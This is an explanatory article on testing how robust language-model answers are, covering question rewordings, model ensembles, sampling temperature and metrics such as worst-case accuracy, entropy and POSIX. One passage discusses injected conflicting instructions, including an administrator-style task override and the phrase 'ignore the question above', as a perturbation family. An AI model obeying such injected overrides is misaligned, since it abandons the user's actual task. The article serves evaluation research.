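# Ensembles and input perturbations as tests of how robust an AI model's answers are

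## What it means for an answer to be robust

An AI model's robustness is the degree to which its output stays the same when something changes that should make no difference to it. For a language model, that output is often an answer to a question. Evaluators can test how robust an answer is without knowing the correct one, by asking the question in another form or asking another model, then comparing the answers.

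Suppose someone asks a language model who was the third person to walk on the Moon, and it correctly answers Pete Conrad. Asked instead which astronaut was third to set foot on the lunar surface, the same model answers Alan Bean, who was fourth. A second model, given the original wording, answers Alan Shepard, who was fifth.

The questioner has now run two tests. The first, rewording the question, varies the input. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, and each altered copy of the question is a variant. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The second test, asking another model, varies the source of the answer. An ensemble is a set of answer sources that are all given the same question. Each source is a member, whether it is a separate model or one of several replies from the same model.

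A published case resembles the hypothetical Moon exchange. In *SAC3*, which presents a method for detecting hallucinations (confident statements that are false), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a model "Is 3691 a prime number?" It is prime, but the model answered no in three repeated replies, twice giving 7 and 13 as divisors and once 7 and 19. Repeating the question didn't expose the error, but rewording it or asking a second model did. Three rewordings, such as "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", each drew a correct yes, and the second model answered yes to the original wording.

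"Yes" is the right answer to every wording in this example, and to all 500 questions in the prime-number dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, so rewording would seem to correct a model that merely leaned towards "yes". The disagreement does show that at least one answer is wrong, but it took arithmetic to find out which.

### A claim with four parts

The word "robust" is vague on its own. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act sets no metrics or acceptable thresholds, and that the existing standard for neural networks refers to maintaining performance under any circumstances. Kumar and Mishra (2025) write in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that the field has no standard definition. Their own definition covers accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness under everything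 from natural noise to deliberate manipulation, so no single experiment could confirm that a model is robust in this sense.

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives a more workable account. It treats robustness as a relation between a target (the thing that should stay stable) and a modifier (the thing that changes), with a domain of permitted changes and a tolerance for how far the target may move. The target *T* is robust if every change *m* in the domain moves *T* by at most the tolerance α. Applied to a language model's answers, this becomes a claim with four parts: which model, which set of input changes, which answers count as the same, and whether the claim concerns the average change or the worst one. The fourth part amends the original definition, which covers only the worst case because it applies to every change, whereas many tests of language models report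 averages.

"Which model" has to include the instructions the model is given. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pathology slides, and found that a single line giving the model a persona significantly changed the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3-VL. A result for the bare model may therefore not hold for a product that adds its own instructions. Swapping in a different model tests whether the answer depends on the choice of model. That is equally useful to know, but it does not test the four-part claim, which is about the original model.

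A claim of robustness should also specify which input changes it covers. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) covers only non-malicious changes that preserve meaning, so its metric doesn't measure robustness to adversarial attacks, which search for an input change that makes the model fail. Even among non-malicious changes, a model that handles typing errors well may not handle paraphrases well.

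Deciding which answers count as the same takes care. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat 0.25 and 1/4 as one answer. They also show that two different wrong numbers count as the same if the grader records only right and wrong, but as different if the grader compares values. A yes and a no can agree when a rewording reverses the question, so Zhang and colleagues compare each question and answer as a pair. Their model's replies about 3691 agreed on the verdict but disagreed on the divisors, so whether they count as one answer depends on what the evaluator wanted to know.

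A model's average accuracy across variants of a question can be far higher than its worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions it answers correctly under every variant. A model that fails exactly one of ten variants of every question has an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-case accuracy of zero. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes a middle ground for classifiers, requiring the model to be right with probability at least 1 − ρ under a random perturbation, where ρ is a chosen tolerance. The model in this example passes on every question when ρ is 0.1 and fails on every question when ρ is 0.05. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies whether it measures the average, the worst case or performance at a given tolerance.

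### Stability, correctness and resistance to attack

An answer can be stable without being right, and neither property makes it safe from an attacker. Four cases show how they come apart.

The second model in the 3691 example correctly answered yes to the original question and to all three rewordings. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT "Is pi smaller than 3.2?", it consistently gave an incorrect answer, even though the correct answer is yes. Someone who knew nothing about prime numbers or pi would see matching replies in both cases and could not tell from them which model was right.

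Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was mostly right but unstable on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. It answered correctly 89.7% of the time on average across wordings, but gave conflicting answers to different wordings of about 15% of the problems. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such failures, where a model answers the original question correctly but gets a paraphrase wrong, as a sign that the model may hold the relevant fact but cannot produce it consistently. That interpretation is more persuasive for open questions than for yes-or-no ones, where a guess is right half the time.

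The remaining case, an answer that is stable under random changes but not under a deliberately chosen one, is clearest in images. Freiesleben and Grote describe an attack on a medical classifier in which noise too faint for a person to notice makes the model label moles, with high confidence, as malignant tumours. Random noise of the same strength would probably not have changed the label. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* cites evidence that adversarial examples, the altered inputs that cause such failures, lie in regions of small volume in the space of possible inputs. A random change therefore rarely produces the kind of input that an attacker searches for.

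A model's answers can also be unstable when its accuracy stays the same. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open-weight model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and when they took the most frequent grade across all wordings of each question. But the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the two on 23.1% of the questions, and the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancelled out. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* found a similar pattern in its pathology models. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the answers to 8–23% of items changed, which matters to a patient whose diagnosis is among them.

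Faghih and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, which are no longer recent, but *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that variation due to wording persists across model sizes and reasoning settings.

### Samples, temperature and two kinds of uncertainty

Answers also vary when the model and the question stay the same. A language model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The same question therefore has many possible replies, each with its own probability. Together, these replies and their probabilities form the model's output distribution for that question, and any one reply is a single draw from it.

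Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention, with probabilities of 73% and 27% at temperature 1, the probabilities become 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5, and 62% and 38% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software takes the top-scoring token each time, so repeating the question should return the same text, and ten identical replies provide no more evidence than one.

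For this reason, tests of self-consistency, the agreement among repeated samples from one model, need a temperature above zero. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), for instance, compares several high-temperature replies, on the reasoning that they agree less when the model is hallucinating. But these tests can also cast doubt on a correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, it answered correctly at temperature zero, but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong. Faghih and colleagues switched sampling off so that any change in the answer had to come from the wording of the question. An evaluator who leaves sampling on needs several replies to each wording to separate the effect of wording from that of sampling.

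Statisticians traditionally distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing being studied (how a fair die will land), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough about it (whether the die is fair). Research on language models has adapted these terms, but they fit loosely. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses aleatoric uncertainty to mean the spread in one model's answers to a fixed question. The randomness here is in the model's replies, since a question such as who walked on the Moon third has a settled answer. The paper uses epistemic uncertainty to mean uncertainty about whether this model is the right one to rely on for the question, and estimates it from cross-model disagreement, the difference in meaning between different models' answers.

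They need the second quantity because a model can be confidently wrong. A model that gives the same false answer in every sample is highly self-consistent and has almost no aleatoric uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues compared five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and looked at the 5% of cases in which a model's own samples agreed most closely. Even in those cases, wrong answers differed significantly more from the other models' answers than right ones did. Ideally, each model would be compared with one whose answers follow the true distribution. Nobody has such a model, so the method uses the other models in the ensemble instead, and it can't detect a mistake that they all share.

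### Origins and appeal

Both tests are older than language models. In sensitivity analysis, modellers in engineering, economics and the natural sciences run a model many times with altered inputs to learn which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in the result. Climate scientists run the same model from slightly different starting states, much as one might reword a question, because a chaotic system magnifies tiny differences. They also compare models from different institutions, much as one might put a question to several language models. Freiesleben and Grote note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the spread across an ensemble to estimate how uncertain its simulations are.

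These methods carry over only partly from climate science to language models. A climate modeller can often estimate how far off a temperature reading could be and vary it within that range, but there is no comparable scale for rewording a sentence. Agreement between models is also stronger evidence in climate science, because researchers can look inside the models for its cause. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of greenhouse gases, whose causal role is built into many climate models that predict warming. Machine-learning models are much harder to inspect, so when several language models agree, an evaluator usually cannot tell whether they share a sound basis for the answer or a common flaw.

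Interest in deliberately chosen changes, as opposed to random ones, grew rapidly after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that image classifiers could fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to see. Later research found that an attack built against one model often works on others, so a second model may not catch what the first one missed.

Both tests appeal to evaluators largely because they can work from text alone and don't need labelled answers. Companies often withhold their models' token probabilities, and even more often the models' internal states, but the methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Hamidieh and colleagues need neither. Labelled answers are expensive to collect and may not exist for the questions people care about most. If a question has exactly one right answer and two replies differ, the evaluator knows that at least one is wrong without knowing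 the right answer. Similarly, if the largest group of matching replies is seven out of ten, at most seven can be right. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since ten matching replies may all be wrong. Someone also has to check that every variant has the same correct answer, because otherwise the upper limit doesn't hold.

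## How a question is changed while its answer stays the same

To run a perturbation test, an evaluator chooses a question, makes variants of it, checks that each variant still has the same correct answer, gives the variants to the model, and compares the replies. The check needs the most care because a faulty variant produces the changed answer the evaluator is looking for, and the evaluator then blames the model for a mistake in the test.

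School maths problems suit the purpose because each has a single numerical answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) starts from the 100 problems that underlie GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces new maths problems from templates. A made-up problem of this kind is "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 31 rolls by noon. How many rolls are left at noon?" The answer is 17 and should stay 17 after any of these changes.

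| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Character noise | "A bakre fills 6 trays wiht 8 rolls each and sels 31 rolls by noon. How many rols are left at noon?" |
| Spacing and layout | The same words, with each sentence on its own line behind a bullet point |
| Paraphrase | "By noon, a baker who filled 6 trays with 8 rolls apiece has sold 31 rolls. How many remain at that point?" |
| Reordered options | The choices "A) 17, B) 23, C) 48, D) 79" become "A) 79, B) 48, C) 23, D) 17" |
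| Added irrelevant text | "The shop across the road sells 20 cakes a day" between the two sentences |
| Longer context | Three paragraphs about the bakery's history and staff before the problem |

Reordering the options works only for multiple-choice questions, and the evaluator has to track the correct answer as its letter changes, for example from A to D. A model that favours a particular letter may change its answer just because the options have moved. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) therefore kept the options in their original order while rewording the questions, so that only the wording varied.

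Golsefid asked each model every variant once and every original question three times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. OpenAI's o4-mini did not, so some of its changed answers may come from sampling. A program then extracted the number from each reply and marked it correct if it was within 0.1% of the right answer. When a reply ignored the requested format, the program took the last number, so it would have read the correct reply "17 of the 48 rolls are left" as 48. Free-text answers are harder to match. Faghih and colleagues used four models to grade the answers to factual questions, and accepted a grade only if at least three of them agreed.

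### Slight changes and severe ones

Golsefid's framework has seven families of perturbation with five levels each. Five are the ones in the table above, excluding reordered options. Another adds instructions that conflict with the task. The last, Knowledge Boundary, makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to refuse or point out the problem.

For most families, the level depends on how much of the text has changed. Golsefid's software compares the original with the variant character by character and computes 1 − 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. Misspelling "rolls" as "rols" gives four matching characters and a combined length of nine, for a score of 0.11. Adding irrelevant text of the same length as the question gives 0.33. The level is based on this score even when the evaluator asked for a different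 level, so if a model is asked for a level 3 paraphrase and writes one that measures as level 2, it is recorded as level 2.

This makes the levels reproducible, but the number of altered characters is a crude measure of difficulty. Swapping the two halves of a question scores high but may do no harm, while deleting the word "not" scores close to zero even though it can reverse the question's meaning. Each family also has its own cut-offs, so level 3 noise and a level 3 paraphrase are not equally severe.

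A graded test applies a change at several levels to show where a model starts to fail, which a test at one level cannot do. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original questions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, collapsed at level 1 with irrelevant sentences and at level 3 with extra background, but never with paraphrasing. An evaluator who tried only a little extra background would have concluded that the model copes with longer context. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, collapsed at level 2 with character noise, so a test with only the lightest typing errors would have missed the collapse.

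The exact level deserves some caution because the family with irrelevant sentences has only 605 variants, or about 120 per level, so a model near the threshold can land on either side of it by chance. The threshold also depends on how many of the original questions the model got right. Phi-4-mini got 72% of them right, so it can get 42% of the variants wrong without collapsing.

Across all seven families, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the original questions to 65% at level 5. It collapsed in only two families, conflicting instructions and Knowledge Boundary, so pooling the results makes the weakness under severe changes look more general than it was. The five Knowledge Boundary levels are five kinds of unanswerable question rather than increasing degrees of one change, and level 5 happens to be the kind that the models handled worst.

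Conflicting instructions are a doubtful member of the set for another reason, which is that the correct answer depends on whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. The evaluator has to decide this before the test. The instructions range from a mild suggestion, through a hint to use the wrong operation, to an override of the task presented as coming from an administrator. All four models in the study collapsed somewhere on this scale, and Golsefid counts that as a weakness because the maths problem itself has not changed. But if a user writes "ignore the question above", it isn't obvious that a number is still the right response.

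### Checking that the correct answer survives

Evaluators define preserving meaning differently. *Brittlebench* accepts a variant if the expected answer is the same and the information needed to reach it is still there. Faghih and colleagues asked their annotators whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". Suppose a rewording of the baker problem says that 31 rolls are left at noon and asks how many the baker has sold. The answer is still 17, because both versions subtract 31 from 48. The rewording meets the *Brittlebench* criteria but not the stricter one, because it asks for a different quantity. If a model then gets it wrong, this may be because the new problem is harder for it, rather than because it is sensitive to wording.

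A more dangerous rewording changes the end of the problem to "How many rolls are left at closing time?" The numbers are unchanged and the question reads well, but the problem doesn't include how many rolls the baker sold in the afternoon. A model that replies "it depends on the afternoon's sales" is right, but a test that expects 17 will record the answer as unstable. Evaluators have three main ways to catch such a variant, and each can miss it.

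An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. Golsefid requires the variant to entail the original, but a variant can pass this one-way check even if it adds a condition that changes the answer. For example, "sells 31 rolls by noon and gives 5 to a neighbour" entails "sells 31 rolls by noon", although the answer is now 12. Faghih and colleagues check in both directions, which solves this problem for paraphrases. A two-way check can't work for added text, though, because the original problem never entails the sentence about the shop across the road. Neither check is well suited to the closing-time variant, which changes only the question, because a question asserts nothing and so, strictly speaking, can't be entailed.

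The second option is to have a language model judge whether the two versions mean the same thing. Golsefid does this in addition to checking entailment, as do Faghih and colleagues. Of the 5,673 candidates in Golsefid's study, 4,473 passed all the automatic checks, but Golsefid did not compare the checks with human judgement. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it may have repeated its own misreadings.

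*Brittlebench* used GPT-5 to judge 2,400 variants with typing errors, missing words, or split or merged words, and it found only five that had lost something essential. The damage came from small changes, such as a split in "greater than" or a missing "of" or "to". GPT-5 agreed with the human annotators on only 94.0% of the variants that both had labelled. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no judgement, most of the other 6% must be variants that people thought damaged and GPT-5 accepted, so the true failure rate may be closer to 6% than to the reported 0.2%.

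Human annotators are the usual standard, but they would probably miss the closing-time variant too. Anyone who has done school maths recognises the intended problem, assumes that the baker sold nothing more, and writes 17. Annotators also see only a sample. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), which tests AI agents on reworded instructions, they checked 328 of 6,554 pairs and found that 319 kept the meaning of the task. The nine faulty pairs stayed in the benchmark, and at that rate the full set would contain about 180. The annotators belonged to the research group that built the benchmark, which is a reason to suspect bias, but they finished before anyone had run a model, and their instructions did not reveal which verdict would help.

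Human checks have shown that a fluent paraphrase does not always keep the question's meaning. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark that generates questions about scientific data from templates, used three models to reword its questions and manually inspected 50 rewordings from each. Nearly all were fluent, but the share that kept the meaning was 96% for GPT-OSS 20B, 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the three. Two sets of paraphrases of the same questions can also differ widely. On TruthfulQA, human annotators agreed with the automatic checks of Faghih and colleagues on 98.0% of pairs, whereas annotators for *Hallucination-R1* judged that a single paraphrase kept the original meaning 83% of the time.

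When each question has many variants, even a small share of faulty ones can badly inflate any measure that counts a question as unstable after a single changed answer. On GSM8K, the annotators agreed with the checks of Faghih and colleagues on 92.4% of pairs. Questions had 8.4 paraphrases each on average, so if the other 7.6% of pairs were all faulty paraphrases scattered at random, about half of the questions would have at least one.

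Faghih and colleagues tested this by also requiring GPT-5 to accept each paraphrase, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. They then recounted the questions on which a model's answer to the original wording differed from its most frequent answer across wordings. The share barely changed for GPT-3.5 (12.70% to 12.77%), but it fell by about half for GPT-4.1 mini (2.66% to 1.35%) and by about a third for GPT-4.1. They conclude that their findings hold under the stricter check, which is plainly true for the weaker models. For the stronger ones, a good part of the apparent instability may have come from the paraphrases, although the numbers are small (GPT-4.1 mini went from about 26 questions to 13). As models improve, faults in the test will probably account for a growing share of the instability it measures.

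*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) has models rewrite questions in the styles of different people. It then checks the variants with two models and uses those on which the checkers disagree to draw error bars around each result. This is a sensible way to report the problem because readers can see how far a result depends on doubtful variants, although the error bars don't reflect faults that both checkers miss.

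### Changes that should change the answer

A program that prints "17" whatever anyone types would pass every test described so far. To catch it, the evaluator changes a fact that affects the answer. If the baker sells 35 rolls instead of 31, the answer should be 13, and a model that still answers 17 has not used the number. In arithmetic questions, the evaluator can also check that the new answer is correct, since a model that switches from 17 to 20 has responded to the change but not correctly.

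*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of change in a less tidy setting. The researchers wrote 1,412 questions that engineers and planners might ask about natural hazards, such as how a hurricane would affect the power grid in a given county. For each question, a search system retrieved the five most relevant abstracts from about 600,000 climate records, and GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 wrote an answer based on them. The researchers then asked each question again with different wording, which should not change the answer's meaning, and again with a different hazard or location, which should.

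GPT-4o and Gemini both did well on the rewordings, with consistency scores of 0.86 to 0.89. Changing the hazard or location should lower consistency, and it did for both models, but Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's. A test that used only rewordings would have made the two models look almost equally good. Shomee and colleagues suggest that Gemini tends to give generic advice that fits many disasters. Their separate measure of specificity supports this, since GPT-4o's answers scored higher with both judge models.

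The comparison has a weakness as a test of the models themselves. A new hazard also brings up new abstracts, so an answer may change because the source material did, even if the wording of the question had little effect on the model. There is also no exact amount by which the answer should change. Some overlap is correct, since advice to keep backup generators is sound in both a hurricane and an ice storm.

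Golsefid's Knowledge Boundary family is a control of the same kind, because the right response changes from a number to an objection. The models usually objected when the problem lacked essential information, scoring 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. They did far worse with impossible premises, such as a baker with 48 rolls selling 60. Phi-4-mini scored 0.47 and the other three models scored 0.07 to 0.08, mostly because they did the arithmetic and returned a number. Yet two of those three, o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under character noise, new layouts, paraphrases or added text.

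### What the variants leave out

The way an evaluator makes the variants limits what the test can find. Random changes are easy to generate in large numbers, but they may not resemble real mistakes. By default, *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error and, within a chosen word, each character a 50% chance, which is far messier than most people's typing. Some real errors also follow patterns, as when dictation software substitutes homophones or someone writing in a second language drops articles.

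Fixed rules, such as adding five quotation marks to each end of a question or reversing the order of its options, produce variants that anyone can reproduce. These variants are also easier to check. Golsefid exempts layout changes from the entailment check because they leave every word and number in place. But a rule makes only the change that someone specified, and rules of this kind never produce a new way of asking the question.

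Language models do produce new wordings, but in their own style. *Brittlebench*, which found model-written paraphrases less harmful than typing errors, suggests that they may make questions easier by standardising the language. The instructions given to the model narrow the range of wordings further. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, so its results cannot show how models cope with them. GPT-4o mini also refused to reword 31 of the 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language. Faghih and colleagues discarded every paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, which removed the small edits that people often make when they repeat a question.

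Faghih and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, arguing that real users vary their wording more than filtered paraphrases do. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* also calls the performance drops it measures a lower bound, in its case because it keeps only rewrites that a checking model has confirmed to contain the necessary information. Both claims hold only if few faulty variants get through the filters, because such variants increase the measured instability.

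Even with a good set of variants, the average result depends on the mix the evaluator assembled. Golsefid's set contains 818 layout changes and 573 paraphrases, so layout counts for more in any pooled figure, whether or not people reformat questions more often than they reword them. To predict how a model will perform in a hospital where doctors dictate their questions, an evaluator would need variants with dictation errors, roughly as often as the doctors' software makes them.

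## How changes in the answers are scored

Once a model has answered every variant, the evaluator must combine its answers into a single score. Some scores can be calculated from overall accuracy alone, others require the individual answers, and the most demanding require the probabilities the model assigned to those answers. A hypothetical test shows how much the choice of score matters. In it, a model answers four arithmetic questions, each in five variants.

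| Question | Correct answer | Typing errors | New layout | Paraphrase | Irrelevant text | Longer context | Times correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 42 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 72 | 90 | 0 |

Ten of the 20 answers are correct, so mean accuracy is 50%. Suppose the model also got A and B right and C and D wrong with the original wording.

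### Accuracy drop, range and worst case

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original questions minus the accuracy on the variants, so it is negative if the model does better on the variants. Kumar and Mishra note that the drop can be an absolute difference or a percentage, so a fall from 80% to 60% may appear as 20 points or as 25%. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across the types of variant, and it lies between 0 and 100 points.

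In the invented test, both are zero. Accuracy is 50% on the originals and in every column, because the longer context made the model get B wrong and C right, and the two changes cancel out. The range also tends to grow with the number of variant types. If chance alone gives each accuracy figure a standard deviation of one point, the expected range is about 2.3 points with five types and 3.7 with twenty.

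Scoring each question separately can reveal changes that cancel out in the total, but some formulas create new problems. The performance drop rate is 1 − *v*/*o*, where *o* is the score on the original question and *v* is the average score on its variants. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that the rate is undefined when the model gets the original wrong and a variant right, as with C. Evaluators generally leave such questions out. Leaving out C gives rates of 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for D, an average drop of about 7%, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. The rate is also lopsided, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875 but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7.

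The paper proposes Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*v* − 2 arcsin √*o*

Dividing by π puts the score on a scale from −1 to 1. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 now scores −0.5 and the reverse scores 0.5. B scores −0.30 and C scores 0.30, so the average is still zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.15. The paper reports both averages. On a set of statements that may be abusive towards a social group, Llama 3 70B, an open-weight Meta model, classified 80% of the originals and 79% of the variants correctly. Its signed average was −0.01 and its absolute average was 0.07, so many of its changes cancelled out in the signed average.

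Cohen's *h* gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A fall from 100% to 80% scores −0.30, while a fall from 60% to 40% scores −0.13. Each question has a single original answer, which is either right or wrong, so accuracy starts at 0% or 100% and one changed variant has a large effect on the score.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in every variant, so each answer must be marked right or wrong. If *Yᵢⱼ* is 1 when the model gets variant *j* of question *i* right and 0 otherwise, worst-case accuracy is the average over questions of the lowest *Yᵢⱼ*. Only question A is right in every variant, so the result here is 25%. Some evaluators use "worst case" to mean accuracy on the type of variant where accuracy is lowest, which here is 50%. *Brittlebench* cites an argument by Cao and colleagues (2024) that the worst case across wordings is more informative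 than the average because it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Worst-case accuracy is misleading when tests use different numbers of variants. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each variant right has a worst-case accuracy of about 90% with five variants and 36% with fifty. The score also treats B, which the model missed once, the same as D, which it never got right.

### Agreement and entropy

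Agreement rate needs the answers but not the correct ones. It is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. If *n* answers fall into groups of identical answers, and group *k* has *nₖ* members, the rate is

Σ *nₖ*(*nₖ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The pairwise agreement rate is the share of pairs of answers that match, from 0 when no two answers match to 1 when all of them do. For example, suppose a test collects five answers to each of four questions, which gives ten pairs per question. All five answers to question A are the same, four of the five are the same for B and for C, and all five differ for D. The rates are then 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.55. Some evaluators instead use the share of answers in the largest matching group, which averages 0.70 for the same answers. An agreement score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which formula produced it.

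Both versions detect the changes in D's answers, which no score based on accuracy can do because all five were wrong. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to measuring sensitivity through accuracy. But agreement doesn't measure correctness, so B and C score the same even though the model was mostly right on B and mostly wrong on C. Agreement by chance also depends on the number of options. A model that guesses at random will match itself half the time on yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time on questions with four options.

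Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

Entropy is 0 when all the answers match and ln *n* when all *n* differ. A scores 0, B and C score 0.50, and D scores 1.61, which is ln 5. Unlike the size of the largest group, entropy also depends on whether the remaining answers match each other. If three of five answers match, entropy is 0.67 when the other two match each other and 0.95 when they don't.

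Entropy treats all differences between answers as equally large, so 49 is as far from 50 as 9,000 is. In free text, "17 rolls" and "seventeen" also count as different unless the evaluator first groups answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

### Sensitivity and consistency in classification

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, apply entropy to classification. One of their datasets, TREC, has 500 test questions, which the model sorts by the type of answer they need, such as a person or a number. The researchers keep each question fixed and use 30 wordings of the instructions, including the original. They average the model's class probabilities across the wordings, calculate the entropy and divide it by ln *C*, where *C* is the number of classes. The resulting sensitivity score runs from 0, when the model always chooses the same class, to 1, when its choices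 are spread evenly over all the classes.

Because this score doesn't require the correct classes, a developer can use it on unlabelled data to find a model's weak spots. When Errica and colleagues ranked the TREC questions by Llama 3's sensitivity, the ten highest all asked for dates, as in "When was the telephone invented?" The correct class was Number, but the instructions didn't specify that dates belonged there. Adding a sentence that put dates in that class cut the ten questions' average sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21, and correct classifications rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. The researchers had chosen these questions for their extreme scores, so any change to the instructions might have lowered some of the scores, but probably not by this much.

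Errica and colleagues also define a score that they call consistency, although it differs from consistency as used elsewhere here. It compares the model's choices on two different questions that have the same correct class, so it does need the correct classes. If *p* and *q* are the average class probabilities for the two questions, the score is

1 − ½ Σ |*p*(*c*) − *q*(*c*)|

where the sum runs over all classes *c*. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the model puts one question in Person under every wording, and puts another in Person under half the wordings and in Entity under the rest. The consistency is then 0.5. When sensitivity is well above zero, high consistency suggests that rewording causes similar mistakes throughout a class, so the instructions may need work. Low consistency suggests that the problem may be the model itself.

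Sensitivity and consistency have to be read alongside accuracy, because a useless classifier can do well on them. A classifier that always answers Person has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1, both perfect scores. Random guessing gives a poor sensitivity, near 1, but its consistency also approaches 1 with enough wordings, because the guesses are spread evenly over the possible answers for every question.

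Sensitivity can also be high when wording has no effect. If a model gives each of two classes a 50% probability under every wording, the average across wordings is 50–50, so the sensitivity score is 1. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model's choice nearly fixed for each wording.

### Scores that use probabilities

The probability a model gives an answer can change even when the answer stays the same. A model might reply "17" to two wordings of a question, with a probability of 90% under one and 60% under the other. The agreement rate is then 1, even though the second reply is much less secure.

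POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, measures such shifts. The evaluator gives the model *N* wordings of a prompt and records the reply *yⱼ* to each wording *xⱼ*. The next step is to calculate how probable each reply would have been under each of the other wordings. The sensitivity for the prompt is

ψ = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* (1/*Lⱼ*) |log(P(*yⱼ* | *xᵢ*) / P(*yⱼ* | *xⱼ*))|

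where *Lⱼ* is the number of tokens in the reply. Dividing by *Lⱼ* makes replies of different lengths comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all prompts in the dataset. It is 0 if no rewording changes the probability of any reply, and it has no upper limit. If "17" is a single token, the two wordings above give a ψ of |ln(0.6/0.9)|, or 0.41.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight small open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For each prompt, they made 20 variants with spelling errors, 20 with a different template (the layout and labels around the question) and 20 paraphrases. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for templates. With natural logarithms, 1.12 means that changing the template typically raised or lowered the probability of a reply by a factor of about three per token. Adding one solved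 example to the prompt cut the template score to 0.51.

The index depends on the exact words of a reply, so it can be high even when two replies say the same thing in different words. This may account for part of the template effect, if a new template changes how the model writes its choice of option. The index also takes a lot of computation, since an original prompt and its 20 variants require 420 comparisons. Calculating it requires the probability of a reply the evaluator specifies, which many commercial services don't provide.

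Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for changes that may not show in the answer. They mask the words of a multiple-choice question in every combination and record the probability of the correct answer each time. They use these probabilities to calculate how much each group of words contributes jointly, which they call an interaction. They then repeat the process with a slightly different template, for example one with "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In the plotted cases where the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size.

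The score divides the absolute change in each important interaction by the mean of its absolute values before and after, then averages the results. It ranges from 0 to 2. Any interaction that changes sign scores 2, so a weak one that barely crosses zero counts as much as a strong one that reverses completely. The score may still give early warning that an answer is about to change, since interactions were less stable when the answer did change, but it matters less to someone who only uses the answers.

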